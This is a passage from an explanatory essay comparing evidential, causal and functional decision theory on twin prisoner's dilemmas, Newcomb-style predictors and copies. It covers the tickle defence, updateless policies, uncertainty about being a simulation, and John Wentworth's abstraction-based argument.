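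A more ambitious proposal is to compare the rules of thumb that produced the estimates. An agent who doesn't yet know what she will do has to use the same rules for every option. She will take one of those options, so the rules are tested even though most of the conditionals aren't. The allies can also run their rules on many other mathematical questions with checkable answers, and then trust the rules that predict best. They can do this separately and combine the best rules, or pool all their rules and evidence from the start. Pooling takes more resources, but it shows how well the rules work together.

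This seems the most reasonable of the proposals because it replaces an untestable dispute with a testable one. It still assumes that rules that predict ordinary mathematics well also work well for judging conditionals about a distant agent. And if the allies improve their rules enough to work out what the distant agent will do, their act is no longer evidence about what that agent will do.

### The tickle defence

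An agent's knowledge about herself can also remove a correlation. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this to argue that evidential decision theory doesn't give foolish advice in cases like the smoking lesion. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains it with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, it screens off her choice from the contents of the box, meaning that her choice gives her no further evidence about the million.

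Real agents rarely get such a signal, but Eells thought they always have a substitute he called a metatickle, which is knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out Eells's reasoning step by step for a smoking case. The same reasoning applies to twins who both inherited a temperament, *C*, that inclines people to cooperate. Let *A* be the agent's cooperating, *S* her twin's cooperating, and *T* a full description of her beliefs and desires.

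1. The temperament can affect a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires, so P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
2. She knows *T*, so in her own probabilities P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Independence runs both ways, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A). Her act tells her nothing about the temperament.
4. Her act was evidence about her twin only because it was evidence about the temperament, so P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

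For this agent *q* and *r* are equal, so she defects, although the shared temperament was a reason to cooperate before she examined her own motives.

The last step assumes that the two acts are independent once one knows whether the common cause is present. Philosophers call this arrangement a conjunctive fork. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober say that Eells's original defence relied on this assumption, and they defend evidential decision theory without it.

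The first step is the weakest when the defence is applied to copies. Eells assumed that the common cause doesn't affect the rule by which the agent turns beliefs and desires into a decision. This is plausible for a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking, but an agent and her copy may share exactly that rule. If she knows everything she believes and wants but hasn't finished reasoning, she still doesn't know what her reasoning will recommend, and that recommendation will be evidence about her copy's. The tickle defence is therefore much more convincing for correlations that come from shared tastes than for those that come from shared reasoning.

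The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the defence also covers shared reasoning. He argued that a prisoner knows her own decision by the end of her deliberation, so acting on it gives her almost no new evidence about the other prisoner's choice, and she should defect.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would reach this point. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the agent becomes more inclined towards whichever option currently looks better, and the gap between her two conditional probabilities shrinks as she becomes more certain of what she will do. If she starts out undecided, the gap is large, so she leans towards taking one box. As she becomes surer, the gap shrinks, and once it falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better and she leans back. She gets stuck where the gap is exactly 0.001, nearly certain that she will take one box.

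Huttegger changes one assumption, so that the gap shrinks throughout deliberation as the agent keeps learning about her own inclinations, and stays closed once it has closed. She can no longer get stuck, and from almost every starting point she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. He says the evidential and causal theories still conflict for an agent who expects not to be fully effective. Khan shows that the method gives no settled answer in the Death in Damascus problem when fleeing carries a small penalty. There, the agent's decision can depend on the path by which the correlation disappears.

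Even if these models are right about Newcomb's problem, they don't settle what an agent with a perfect copy should imagine at the end of deliberation, when she has decided to cooperate but considers defecting. Jeffrey's argument requires her to imagine a slip that happens only in her, so that her copy still cooperates and she gains $1,000. If she instead imagines reconsidering her decision, her copy reconsiders too.

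### Knowledge about the other players

Oesterheld makes a similar point about knowledge of the other players: "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In his example, a player in the 20-person game takes her postcard, marked C, to the post office. The postal worker has read replies to these games for years and can predict them almost perfectly. He tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, and offers her a pen so she can change her answer.

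She now has much better evidence about the others than her own choice could give her, so she expects about the same number of them to cooperate whatever she does. She therefore changes her C to a D. But the postal worker has told every player something similar, and each has reasoned as she did, so his prediction comes true. The information he gave them leaves nearly everyone worse off. They would also have defected if he had told them that all the others were cooperating.

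Oesterheld's solution is for players to act as they would have committed to act before they received the information. This is the updateless approach, which he illustrates with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after tails. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, an ordinary evidential agent sees only a loss of $100 and refuses, while an updateless agent pays. In the postal worker's game, updateless players ignore his prediction and cooperate. They keep the benefit of the correlation, but they no longer follow the evidential formula, which requires them to base their probabilities on everything they know when they choose.

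### Which reasons the copies share

An agent's act is evidence about what other agents do only if they might act for the same reason. Oesterheld imagines Anna, who bandages her wounded right arm to stop the bleeding. She shouldn't conclude that people everywhere are bandaging their right arms, since most of them aren't bleeding. Similarly, a player who cooperates because she accepts the argument from correlation learns nothing about what 19 opponents will do if they are known to dismiss that argument.

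Oesterheld uses this to answer a selfish proposal from a player called Dennis, who reasons that if his decision settles what it is rational for everyone to do, he should settle on "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But the other players share his wish to be the one exception, not an interest in enriching him. His reasoning is therefore evidence that a player called Dana will adopt "cooperate, unless your name is Dana", and if all the players make exceptions of themselves, everyone defects.

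The same point applies to medical cases. In one, a study finds that a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, although chewing gum protects against abscesses. An evidential agent seems to have reason to avoid gum, because chewing is a sign of the gene. Oesterheld replies that the people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. If an agent abstains because she has read the study and applied evidential decision theory, her abstaining has a different explanation and is little evidence about her genes, just as someone who knows that a sprinkler has watered the lawn can't infer from the wet grass that it rained.

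Oesterheld doubts that agents correlate only with very close copies of themselves, because agents with quite different values and ways of estimating probabilities can all follow evidential decision theory, and could recognise the same argument for cooperating. He also thinks negative correlations are unlikely. If someone believed that 0.1% of agents cooperate and then learned that one randomly chosen agent did, she would raise her estimate. He admits that nobody has a general method for working out how decisions correlate, and his conclusions about distant agents rest on intuition at this point.

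### Correlation without control

Critics object that the evidential theory counts correlations that give the agent no control over anything. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had struck her, so under the evidential theory she takes the $1.

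The evidential agent can reply that the problem is her starting beliefs. Taking the $100 looks worse only if doing so would raise the probability of a ray above about 10%. An agent who initially thought she was equally likely to take either sum would regard taking the $100 as almost no evidence of a ray, and would take it. But the agent in the example always takes the $1 unless a ray strikes, so her beliefs are accurate, and the formula gives her no reason to change them.

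Another case, Soares and Levinstein's predictor who looks only at eye colour, is less troubling for evidential agents than it looks. An agent who knows that her eyes are blue already knows what the predictor predicted, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and she takes both boxes, as a functional agent does. The two theories disagree only if she doesn't know her own eye colour.

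In place of the smoking lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a blackmail case that self-knowledge doesn't fix. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it is true and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these holds:

- She has no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
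- She has termites, and she will not pay.

Once the letter has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites, and refusing is conclusive evidence that she does. She expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. People who would pay are as likely to have termites as people who wouldn't, and they lose $1,000 whenever they have none.

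One evidentialist reply is to deny that control matters, as Leslie did with his idea of quasi-causing. Hofstadter compared players in his game to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. A player who reasons her way to C learns that everyone who reasons as she does will also reach C, and she can act on this without any mysterious influence over them. This is a persuasive defence of cooperating with copies, but a much less persuasive defence of paying the blackmailer, because termites don't reason and the payment is evidence only of which kind of letter the payer received.

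The other reply is to choose a policy before any letter arrives. If termites have probability *p*, a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × *p* on average, and a policy of paying costs that plus $1,000 × (1 − *p*). Refusing is therefore better on evidential grounds, with no appeal to causes or functions. But the agent must stick to the policy when the letter arrives and paying looks like better news, so she needs the same updateless approach that lets players ignore the postal worker.

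## Causal decision theory: the copy's choice is held fixed

A causal agent considers what each option would cause and ignores anything it is merely a sign of. She refuses to pay the blackmailer even after the letter arrives, because paying can't get rid of termites. She also defects in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because her cooperating would only be a sign that her twin cooperates too.

### The formula and the dominance argument

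In the expected utility formula, the causal agent replaces the hooked arrow with Pearl's *do* operator, applied to her own physical act:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | x, do(a)) · U(oⱼ)

She first updates her beliefs on her observations, *x*. She then sets her act to *a*, which deletes every arrow into that act in her causal graph. If she instead learned that she had cooperated, she could infer what caused her to cooperate, and from that infer the other effects of those causes, including her twin's choice. Setting her act doesn't support this inference, because the act no longer depends on those causes.

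*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) includes a graph of the prisoner's dilemma with a node for common causes behind both decisions. These could be a decision theory course both players took or a briefing before the game. For twins, they would include a shared design. When a causal agent sets her act, she cuts the arrow from this node to her own decision and leaves the arrow to her twin's decision in place. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that adding the shared decision function to the graph wouldn't help, because a causal agent would also cut the link from it to her own decision.

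Some causal theorists don't use graphs. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, writes the formula with a "causal probability function", which represents the agent's judgments about what she can influence. Most theorists interpret it as the probability that something would happen if she chose the act. With or without graphs, the twin's probability of cooperating, *p*, is the same in both hypotheticals.

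The agent doesn't need to estimate *p*, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating, meaning that it is better in every possible state of the world. Dominance reasoning goes wrong when the act influences which state occurs, as in the case of the student who concluded that studying was pointless. Causal theorists therefore apply it only to states that the act doesn't influence, such as the twin's choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) cites Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce as holding that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy.

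Suppose a friend has watched the twin choose and wants the agent to end up as rich as possible. She will advise the agent to defect, whatever she saw. The agent knows this without asking, so ignoring the advice seems perverse. An evidential agent can reply that the advice suits someone who knows what the twin did, which the agent does not.

### How facts about the copy enter the forecast

A causal agent can still use facts about how similar she and her twin are to estimate *p*. If she expects to defect and knows that her twin runs the same code, she should expect her twin to defect too. If *p* is 1%, cooperating is worth $10,000 and defecting is worth $11,000. A better estimate of *p* changes both figures but not the $1,000 difference between them.

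In other games, what she should do depends on her forecast of the copy's choice. Suppose that she and her copy must each choose one of two doors, and each gets $100 if they choose the same one. If she knows that their code examines the left door first and tends to select it, she should choose the left door. Knowing which door their shared function selects would be just as useful as this fact about low-level structure. Neither level has a special status for her, because she uses facts about either one only to predict the copy's choice, as she would use facts about a stranger's habits.

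One objection is that she is choosing on the basis of figures she shouldn't believe. Her calculation values cooperating at $10,000, but if she cooperates with a perfect copy, she will receive $1,000,000. A causal theorist can answer that the $10,000 measures what the act contributes, given her present beliefs about the twin. This answer is consistent, but it means she can't use her expected utilities to predict her own payoff.

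### Deterministic twins

The most difficult case for the causal theory removes every difference between the twins. A deterministic AI program wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy and gives the two programs identical inputs: a simulated room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. They are too far apart for a signal to travel between them before both have chosen, so a causal agent takes the $1,000.

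The two programs always write the same thing on their whiteboards. If someone offered one of them $10,000,000 to make the boards differ, it would fail, however elaborate its plan, because its copy would carry out the same plan. Likewise, barring a malfunction, one program can't press the button to send money while the other presses the button to take it, but the dominance argument uses the payoffs from those cases.

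Causal theorists usually explain the wealth of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people. That explanation doesn't apply to copies choosing whether to cooperate, because there is no predictor. The argument for cooperating also doesn't depend on a commitment made before the copying, since the program can go through the whole argument afterwards.

If the copying happened on Monday and the programs choose on Friday, Monday's state and the code already determine what both will do. If a program cooperates, it will always have been true that Monday's state led to cooperation. Defenders of cooperation say that the program controls this fact without changing anything that happened on Monday, much as people in a deterministic world can control a future that the past has already fixed. A causal theorist can accept that only one outcome is possible and still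 deny that this is control. On her view, a deterministic agent who deliberates always has to consider acts that the past rules out, and the agent should imagine as few other changes as possible when considering them.

Small copying errors weaken the impression that one program controls the other, though the case for cooperating doesn't require exact copies. Suppose the programs practise with play money, and one decides to spin around and press whichever button it sees first. An exact copy would press the same button, but a near-copy might not, even if it makes the same choice in serious decisions. Some of the intuitive force of the original case therefore comes from the match in low-level detail. Once real money is at stake, though, the programs have no reason to choose on a whim, and their payoffs depend on how well their choices match under those incentives.

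### Separate verdicts on acts and dispositions

A causal theorist can reply that deterministic twins show which disposition earns more, not which act is rational. Programs disposed to cooperate do better because their copies are cooperative too. With its copy's choice held fixed, each of these programs would have gained another $1,000 by defecting.

MacAskill develops this into global causal decision theory. An agent can use causal expected utility to assess anything, including acts, characters and rules, and the right one in each category is the one with the highest expected utility. If the other player in a prisoner's dilemma would use the money poorly, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. MacAskill says being a cooperator would be right if the agent will face repeated dilemmas, if past cooperation brings new opportunities, or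 if other people can tell what sort of person she is. He compares this to consequentialism, on which people may do more good by becoming the sort who keep promises without calculating. He doesn't regard it as "rational irrationality", because the disposition to cooperate is rational even though the act of cooperating is irrational.

None of these conditions holds for isolated twins who play once. The remaining reason to have a cooperative disposition is that the copy will have it too, and whether this reason applies depends on when the agent acquires the disposition. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, make the same point about a predictor who relies on an agent's DNA at birth. Committing to one box later in life has no effect on that prediction, so a causal agent would still commit to taking both. A program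 that becomes cooperative before the copying gives the disposition to both twins, but afterwards it can change only itself. After the copying, global causal theory therefore favours defecting both as an act and as a disposition. It handles the deterministic twins poorly, because the argument for cooperating in that case is just as strong after the copying as before.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests also assessing the output of the agent's algorithm for the inputs she has received. If intervening on that output counts as causing the response of everything that runs the algorithm, global causal theory recommends cooperating. But the agent then intervenes on the type instead of the token, as functional theorists do. Whether this is still causation depends on how one defines a cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the twin dilemma to show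 how subtle that definition is.

### Not knowing which copy one is

Changing a causal agent's beliefs about where she is, rather than her decision theory, can also get her to cooperate. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent, and she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If she isn't, taking one box costs her $1,000. With a 50% chance of each, taking one box is better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

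The method also works for some imperfect predictors. Cooper and colleagues describe one who is right 75% of the time because she tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. Philosophers disagree about how probable the agent should then think it is that she is the simulation. "Halfers" keep each side of the coin at one half and divide the tails half between the two agents who would exist, which gives one quarter. "Thirders" count the expected number of agents in each position, which gives one third. Either figure favours one box:

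| Predictor | Chance of being the simulation | Causal advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|
| Always simulates | 1/2 | $499,500 |
| Simulates on tails, halfer | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Simulates on tails, thirder | 1/3 | about $332,667 |

All these figures assume that the simulation cares about what the real agent receives. Suppose instead that each cares only about herself, and that the predictor switches the simulation off as soon as the simulation has chosen. If the agent is the simulation, her choice affects nothing she cares about. If she is real, taking both boxes earns her $1,000 more than taking one, so she takes both. Philosophers call this kind of self-concern indexical selfishness, because it is concern for whoever "I" refers to.

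In the twin dilemma, the result depends on which twin the agent wants money for. Suppose she can't tell which twin she is but wants money for the original either way. If she is the original, cooperating costs the original $1,000. If she is the copy, cooperating gives the original $1,000,000. At even odds, the advantage of cooperating is again $499,500, as one would expect if the dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems. But if she wants money for whichever twin she is, defecting gains her $1,000 in either position, so her uncertainty makes no difference. The deterministic programs were selfish in this way, so uncertainty about location wouldn't lead them to cooperate unless their values also changed.

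### What Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this method extends. In their model, the agent chooses a policy, a probability for each act. Other parts of the world, which they call dependants, have their own policies, which vary with hers according to a "dependence function". For a perfect copy, this function returns the agent's own policy. The agent's utility depends on the outcome of the whole problem, so she values the same outcomes whichever dependant she thinks she might be.

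They call a policy *ex ante* optimal if it has the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's adopting it. This is an evidential standard. They want to know whether a causal agent could be satisfied with such a policy. She is satisfied if, expecting to follow it at every other point, she can't do better by changing her act at the one point where she is now. Earlier work by Piccione and Rubinstein had shown that, with a thirder's beliefs, she always can be when all the dependants are exact copies. Cooper and colleagues extend this in three ways:

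- If each dependant's policy could result from sampling a fixed number of the agent's acts and responding to them, the agent can treat the samples as simulations of herself. She can then be satisfied with every *ex ante* optimal policy. This is possible exactly when the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients.
- If the function is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it. As the approximations improve, some of the policies that satisfy the agent come arbitrarily close to an optimal one.
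- If the function is differentiable, meaning that it responds smoothly to small changes in her policy, no simulations are needed. She assigns probabilities to being each dependant using weights based on how its policy responds to such changes, and every optimal policy again satisfies her.

Their main example has twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that prevents new memories and makes her choice twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's utility is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora would behave this way if, on each occasion, she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority choice with probability 5/6. Her two choices would then involve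 six simulated Dorotheas alongside the real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated.

The optimal policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which yields about 2.19. A Dorothea who reasons causally can be satisfied with this policy, but she can also be satisfied with always defecting, which yields about 2.08, or with cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy available and yields about 1.68. The theorems show that causal reasoning is compatible with the best policy, but not that it would lead an agent to adopt it.

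The results do not extend to every problem in which a dependant's policy can jump abruptly when the agent's changes slightly. In one such problem, no reasonable beliefs about location support the only optimal policy. Beliefs are reasonable here if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, thinks that her act there makes the copy more likely to do the same, and gives no probability to situations that can't arise.

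The other limit concerns randomness. Suppose the agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates her once and puts $3 in the box the simulation didn't take, choosing at random if it took neither. If the agent and the simulation randomise independently, she can toss a coin between the boxes and gain 50 cents on average. If they share a random source, they always pick the same box, so any box she buys is empty and the best policy is to take neither. But a causal agent would still rather buy a box than take neither, because whatever she expects the simulation to do, at least one box has at least an even chance of holding $3 and costs only $1.

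In both versions, an exact copy follows the same policy as the agent. The versions differ in whether the agent and its copy draw on the same randomness. This is a feature of their low-level structure, and it changes the best policy. A functional theorist could reply that the random source is one of the function's inputs, so the agents receive the same input in one version and different inputs in the other.

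### How detailed a simulation must be

An agent can be unsure whether she is the simulation only if the simulation has the same evidence as she does. If the simulation could read on a sign that it was a simulation, it could take one box while the real agent took both, and the prediction would be wrong. A commenter on MacAskill's essay makes this point about one of his cases, in which an agent sees a bomb in one of two open boxes and knows that a predictor simulated her earlier. She knows that she is real if the simulation saw no bomb, but she can't tell if it also saw one.

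Many predictors work without running anything the agent could mistake for herself. They might look at her genes or at how similar people have behaved. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that only an entity's behaviour or function matters to whether she might be that entity. Their suggestion covers many more cases, but it makes the agent's beliefs about who she is depend on the functional theorist's criterion.

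In 2026, critics of functional decision theory were still disputing whether an agent could be the simulation at all. They stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent, who is conscious, knows she isn't the simulation. Defenders reply that if she can notice this difference and act on it, the simulation will predict her badly. Others hold that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. The first reply has some force, since a simulation that computes the same function will also conclude that it is conscious and real. But it could reach that conclusion without being conscious. If consciousness depends on the machinery as well as the function, matching the function isn't enough to make the agent uncertain whether she is the simulation.

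On another view, "you" refers to both identical copies until they observe different things. There is no fact beyond the physical facts about which copy you are, so you have nothing to be uncertain about. The agent's act then happens in both places, and she should count both effects. In Newcomb's problem, this makes taking one box better by $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000. The causal agent who divided her credence between the two places got half that figure because she assumed that she was in only one of them.

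On this view, how much two systems must share depends on what they have to do alike. They need the same whole mind to make the same drawing on two whiteboards, but to cooperate in a simple game they need only the same decision procedure, which is a much smaller part of each. People who identify with their whole selves may say that they control a distant copy, while others will say that a shared procedure governs both. Both groups cooperate, and this part of their disagreement is largely about how to use the word "you".

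Neither approach deals easily with twins who can tell themselves apart. Cooper and colleagues note that if the twins wear differently coloured shoes, and each considers only positions that match what she currently sees, causal theory may not support the best policy. They therefore allow an agent to give some probability to being a dependant whose observations differ from hers. A twin who can see that her shoes are black would have to give some probability to being the one in brown shoes. If she rejects that possibility as absurd, she has no causal reason to cooperate.

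## The abstraction argument: shared internals tie copies together

The functional, evidential and causal theories all start with an agent who has options, and they differ over what else should change when she imagines taking one. In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (April 2020), John Wentworth starts a step earlier by asking whether it is correct to describe one copy, taken alone, as an agent at all.

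In his case, two instances of one program both have full knowledge of the set-up, and the outcome depends on both of them. Wentworth suspected that one could reach a conclusion similar to functional decision theory's from facts about which models of the two instances are accurate, without first deciding how an agent ought to choose. He reasoned as follows:

1. To call running code an "agent" is to replace a detailed description of it with a short one, on which its output for any input is whatever maximises some objective. The short description leaves out how the code finds the maximum.
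2. This kind of summary is a valid abstraction only if the details it leaves out of one part of the world are independent of the details it leaves out of other parts.
3. Two copies have the same internal structure, so the details left out of one are not independent of the details left out of the other.
4. It is therefore not valid to describe one copy as an agent by itself, but it can be valid to describe both copies together as one agent.

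### When an abstraction is valid

The requirement of independence comes from Wentworth's earlier post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. An astronomer predicting the sun's path treats the other stars as points. She needs each star's mass and the position of its centre, but not how the mass is distributed. In general, a good summary of something keeps the information that is relevant far away from it and drops the rest.

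"Far away" doesn't have to mean distant in space. Someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end without knowing her exact route out of the Bay Area, as long as she knows which highway she will take and roughly when she will arrive.

Wentworth applied the idea to several parts of the world at once in a more polished write-up, *public static what is abstraction*. Let L₁ and L₂ be the low-level details of two parts that are far apart, and let H₁ and H₂ be summaries calculated from those details. The abstraction is valid if

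P(L₁, L₂ | H₁, H₂) = P(L₁ | H₁) × P(L₂ | H₂)

Given both summaries, the details of one part provide no further information about the details of the other. This happens when noise between the parts wipes out everything except the summaries. On a computer chip, for instance, the exact voltages in two distant circuits are roughly independent given the binary values they represent. The formula allows the summaries themselves to depend on each other in any way. For example, stars attract one another, so the position of one can be evidence about the position of another without making the abstraction invalid.

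In the comments on his 2020 essay, Wentworth described a way to test for validity. Suppose an astronomer has detailed data on one star and wants to know what they imply about the details of another. She can go through the summaries in three steps:

1. Low to high: she uses the details of the first star to work out its mass, momentum and position.
2. Across: she uses her high-level model to predict the mass, momentum and position of the other star.
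3. High to low: she uses this prediction to update her beliefs about the other star's details.

If the abstraction is valid, she reaches the same beliefs she would have reached by reasoning directly from one star's details to the other's.

A commenter questioned why the details had to be independent, since a calculation of the sun's path would still work if two stars ten light-years away happened to be identical. Wentworth replied that an abstraction has to be reliable for a whole class of questions, such as how any of the stars will move while they are far apart. For a single question, one might as well calculate the answer directly. He also distinguished accidental matches from systematic ones. Two dice sometimes show the same number, and two stars might happen to flare in the same pattern, but neither match invalidates an abstraction. The abstraction breaks down if an astronomer can improve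 her forecast of solar flares by watching flares on other stars.

The commenter then realised that they had been using "abstraction" in different senses. In computer science, an abstraction hides the details and need not imply anything about them. In Wentworth's sense, an abstraction is a summary that carries information about the details. For example, an astronomer can infer average mass from a star's class.

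### Two programs and one coin

An example shows how copies fail the test. Suppose two programs, Alpha and Beta, can play the twin prisoner's dilemma. Alpha calculates the value of cooperating before the value of defecting, and Beta does so in the opposite order. Each then returns the act with the higher value, so they compute the same function. An engineer tosses a fair coin and installs Alpha on two machines if it lands heads, or Beta on both if it lands tails. An observer knows all this but hasn't seen how the coin landed.

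| Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Actual probability | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Alpha | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Alpha | Beta | 0 | 1/4 |
| Beta | Alpha | 0 | 1/4 |
| Beta | Beta | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each machine is summarized as "returns the act with the higher value", which is true in every row. The observer opens machine 1 and finds Alpha. If she reasons through the summaries, she learns nothing new about what machine 1 does, and so nothing new about what machine 2 does. She still thinks it is 50% likely that machine 2 runs Alpha. But she is certain that it does if she reasons directly from one program to the other. The two ways of reasoning give different answers, so the abstraction is invalid.

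But her discovery doesn't change what she expects either machine to do. If the coin had landed the other way, both machines would have returned the same acts as before.

Wentworth compares copies to two organisms of one species, where one's genome contains information about the other's. He stresses that he means the structure of the code, not the values it stores. Two copies with different inputs hold different numbers in memory but run the same program. His argument therefore treats the structure as a variable that could have been different.

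This assumption makes the result depend on what the observer already knows. A biologist who has the full genome of one member of a clone learns nothing new about that genome by sequencing another member. Similarly, an observer who saw the coin land heads already knows that both machines run Alpha, so she learns nothing new about machine 2 by opening machine 1, and the test no longer fails. This is a problem for Wentworth's argument, because his two instances have full knowledge of the set-up, which presumably includes their own source code. They aren't uncertain about the structure, so for them it can't be correlated with anything. They may still be uncertain about what their code will return, but that is different from being uncertain about the structure.

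### One box or two

Wentworth's remedy is to draw a single box around both instances and their source code, and treat everything inside it as one agent. The details the instances share are then all inside one part of the model, and only separate parts need to be independent. He adds that whatever is in the box must actually maximise something, so one can't draw a box around every instance of an arbitrary script and call the group a maximiser.

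This condition matters in the twin dilemma. Suppose both machines run a causal program that tries to get money only for its own machine. Both defect, whereas a single agent who controlled both machines and wanted money for both would make them cooperate. An observer who modelled the pair as that single agent would predict their acts wrongly, even though their code is identical. Shared internals are therefore not enough to make two copies behave as one agent, and pointing them out gives a causal program no reason to cooperate.

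Wentworth's proposal is easier to defend as advice to someone designing agents. He wanted to ask whether a particular agent abstraction is valid instead of asking "Is this optimal?" A designer who wanted a system to perform well in more situations would look for ways to make the abstraction valid in more of them. She would decide at the start what counts as optimal and then check whether the system fits the abstraction.

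He considered this an advantage because other approaches must first define "optimal". Cooperating with a perfect copy is optimal if the only possibilities are that both cooperate or both defect, but not in the usual game-theoretic analysis. That analysis uses Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices in which no player can gain by changing only her own.

Two separate boxes can also pass the test if the name of the program is added to each machine's summary, so that it becomes "runs Alpha and returns the act with the higher value". If the programs have no other relevant details, nothing correlated is left out. The two summaries match perfectly, but the formula allows this, just as it allows the positions of two stars to depend on each other. Wentworth doesn't consider this option, because an agent abstraction in his sense keeps only input-output behaviour. His argument therefore shows that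 two separate functional descriptions leave out something the copies share, but not that the copies have to count as one agent.

The test can also pass when the copies' outputs match. If the engineer tossed a separate coin for each machine, the programs would be independent and two boxes would be valid by Wentworth's test. The machines would still return the same act. Wentworth himself raises a version of this problem, in which two systems compute the same function because of convergent evolution.

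### Details that don't affect the outcome

Wentworth lists another problem before that one and considers it more serious. The payoff depends on what the copies do, not on how they work it out, so he asks, "Why care about anything irrelevant to the outcome?" This confused a reader, because Wentworth had just given a reason to care about the details. Wentworth explained that the one-copy description gives wrong answers only to questions about correlations between the copies' internal calculations. An agent who cares about the outcome may never need to ask those questions.

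Programmers say that an abstraction "leaks" when details it was meant to hide have effects outside it. One leak that plainly matters is row hammer, which a reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* mentioned. Repeated use of one row of computer memory disturbs the electrical charges in neighbouring rows and can change the data there. If that happens, a programmer who ignores the charges will be wrong about what her program outputs. Alpha and Beta have no such effect on each other, and the leak between them affects only what an observer can infer about their code.

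The same post distinguishes two senses in which a detail can be relevant far away. It is predictively relevant if learning it changes what one expects elsewhere, and causally relevant if changing it would change what happens elsewhere. Wentworth wrote that prediction depends on the first sense and planning on the second. A one-copy description of Alpha is valid by the causal standard. If a technician replaces Alpha with Beta on machine 1, machine 2 still runs Alpha, and both machines return the same acts as before. The description fails only when someone learns which program is on machine 1.

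*public static what is abstraction* contains a similar case. Someone writing code to sort a list must get the right output for every input but can choose the steps. For this purpose, the function from inputs to outputs is an adequate summary of the code. Causal theorists can therefore accept Wentworth's definition and still treat each copy as a separate agent. An evidential agent cares about predictive relevance only when it concerns something that affects her payoff, so she also needs a reason to care whether machine 2 runs Alpha.

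Wentworth's tentative reason is that he doesn't want the agent to know its own functional behaviour, because that knowledge leads to what he calls diagonalisation problems. A program that could predict its own output might be written to return the opposite, and then no prediction it made could be right. If the agent doesn't know what its function returns, the known correlation between the copies' internals gives it information about the correlation between their acts.

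To see how this could work, suppose instead that an agent on machine 1 doesn't know that Alpha and Beta compute the same function, and hasn't worked out what either returns. She doesn't know which one she is running, and she thinks each has an even chance of returning "cooperate", independently of the other.

- If one coin selected the program for both machines, the machines are certain to act alike.
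- If each machine had its own coin, they run the same program half the time. When they run different programs, they still act alike half the time. The total probability of a match is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

Facts about shared code now change how strongly she should expect the other machine to match her. In the twin dilemma, an evidential agent cooperates either way, because 75% is well above Lewis's threshold of 50.05%. But in a game with closer payoffs, the difference could change her choice.

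This makes shared internals useful to an agent who doesn't yet know whether two programs compute the same function. Once she learns that Alpha and Beta do, the probability of a match is 1 in both versions, and the number of coins the engineer tossed no longer matters. On this reading, low-level structure is evidence of functional correlation, which functional theorists already accept, and has no separate role once the function is fixed.

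Wentworth was not satisfied with his reply either. He suspected that one could avoid the appeal to ignorance by defining a hypothetical as an operation that replaces information about the agent's function with other information. Pearl's *do* operator does something comparable to a single variable. Wentworth hadn't worked the idea out. He wrote that it looked promising "largely on the basis of pattern-matching", and that he didn't yet see why the validity of this particular abstraction mattered.

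### Missing data or unfinished calculation

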